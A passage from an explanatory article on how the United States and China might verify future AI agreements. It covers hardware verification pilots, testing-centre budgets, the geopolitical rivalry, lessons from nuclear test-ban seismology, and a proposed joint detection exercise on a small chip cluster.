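A power meter could help check the first claim but would reveal little about which safety tests a model had passed. Amodo acknowledges that some tools are useful for only one claim, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. Incident reports could help answer that question. For example, if most serious incidents came from models that companies used internally before release, governments might care more about which model was running than how much computation had gone into training it.

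Other tools would be useful for many different rules. Equipment that records what passes through a data centre's cables, or a facility that can repeat a calculation, could support any of the three claims. Engineers can test whether such equipment withstands tampering before the wording of a treaty is final. It makes sense to start developing these general tools now and to use what governments learn from incidents to guide the more specialised ones.

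Some of this work has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that taps network traffic and repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo would benefit if governments bought more verification technology, so its confidence that the problem is solvable deserves some caution. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the technical side of the test plan and tries to defeat the methods. It publishes the results, including failures, so they should be better evidence than the companies' descriptions of their own work.

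Work on shared information and work on verification could compete most obviously for money. The main US government centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. The Board's optimistic estimate for verification hardware was tens of millions of dollars. If the American centre had to pay for that from its existing budget, it would have very little left for testing models or handling incident reports, but the US government as a whole could afford both kinds of work.

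### How much room the rivalry leaves

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore has reason to fear that an agreement would make it lose the race.

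Events since then have mostly fitted his assessment. At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before he met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump's "joint guardrails" sound stronger than the September agreement, but nobody can say whether they will be stronger in practice until the two governments publish what they contain.

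The rivalry also extends to their partners. On 15 November the State Department released a declaration by the United States and nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative with 26 signatories. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which now has 37 members. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, compares the two groups to the opposing Cold War alliances. It also points out that the division is incomplete. Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China within days of signing the American declaration.

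A government that accepts the sceptics' view would spend money on satellites, chip accounting and spies. This carries little political risk, because it would do much of it anyway. But it would still struggle to tell from outside whether its rival was training a dangerous model, which is what it most wants to know.

Rivalry can also make unilateral monitoring harder. When Chinese companies rent American chips in overseas data centres, the operators know who their customers are. If new restrictions push the work onto Chinese chips in China, American officials will lose some of that information. Bessent says China is already ordering few H200s as it tries to build its own supply of chips. Washington may well consider the loss worthwhile if the restrictions slow Chinese AI, but it would have to rely even more on estimates of what Chinese factories produce.

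The sceptical view is a stronger objection to inspections than to research. American inspectors need China's consent to enter a Chinese data centre, but the United States can test a power meter in its own laboratories without it. Working alone has limits, however, because Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a device that only Americans had designed, and would want their own engineers to examine it before relying on it.

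The Institute's recommendations contain a similar tension. The Institute wants the United States to prepare for cooperation with China and also to extend its lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A larger lead might make American politicians more willing to accept a pause, but it could make the same pause much less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to stay further behind.

McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. That aim is modest, but it doesn't require either country to give up the AI race.

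### What seismologists did before the test ban

Scientists spent two decades working together on ways to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests before governments agreed to one. In 1976 the international disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members came from both sides of the Cold War. Its task was to work out how countries could combine their seismic records to detect underground explosions. It had no power to negotiate a treaty or to accuse anyone of breaking one.

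The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984, countries mainly exchanged short measurements, such as when seismic waves reached their stations. In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, which experimental data centres used to locate the source of each tremor. The third trial began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and became the starting point for the treaty's sensor network. By the time the treaty opened for signature in 1996, governments had already seen a version of its seismic system working.

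The group's history shows that rivals can do useful technical work before they agree on a rule, but not that such work leads to an agreement. The experts had been meeting for most of two decades before serious negotiations began, and the end of the Cold War probably changed governments' minds more than better seismic data did.

Other nuclear examples followed a different order. Amodo cites Project Vela, a research programme that the United States started in 1959 to improve its ability to detect nuclear tests. The first treaty to restrict such tests came four years later. Amodo also cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests, but had not ratified it, partly because of disputes about verification. They agreed on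 new verification rules after the experiment and ratified the treaty in 1990. So a commitment can come before the means of checking it, although this treaty took sixteen years to enter into force.

AI is a harder case than seismology. The seismologists knew they were looking for explosions, while governments have not decided whether an AI agreement should limit training runs, automated research or particular capabilities. Countries could share earthquake records, which scientists wanted anyway, without revealing much about their weapons, but records from an AI data centre could expose a company's most valuable secrets. The seismologists also had time, because an explosion in 1995 shook the ground in much the same way as one in 1976. If engineers spent twenty years on a system to verify AI training, the chips and training methods they had designed it for would probably be long out of use.

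A joint trial for AI would therefore have to be quicker and involve no valuable secrets. American and Chinese engineers could use a small cluster of ordinary chips and an openly released model, with one team trying to hide a training run and the other trying to find it. They could also rehearse using the incident channel by sending each other alerts about invented accidents and checking whether the right officials received them in time. Neither exercise would require a promise to limit AI, and a failure would do much less harm than one during a real crisis.
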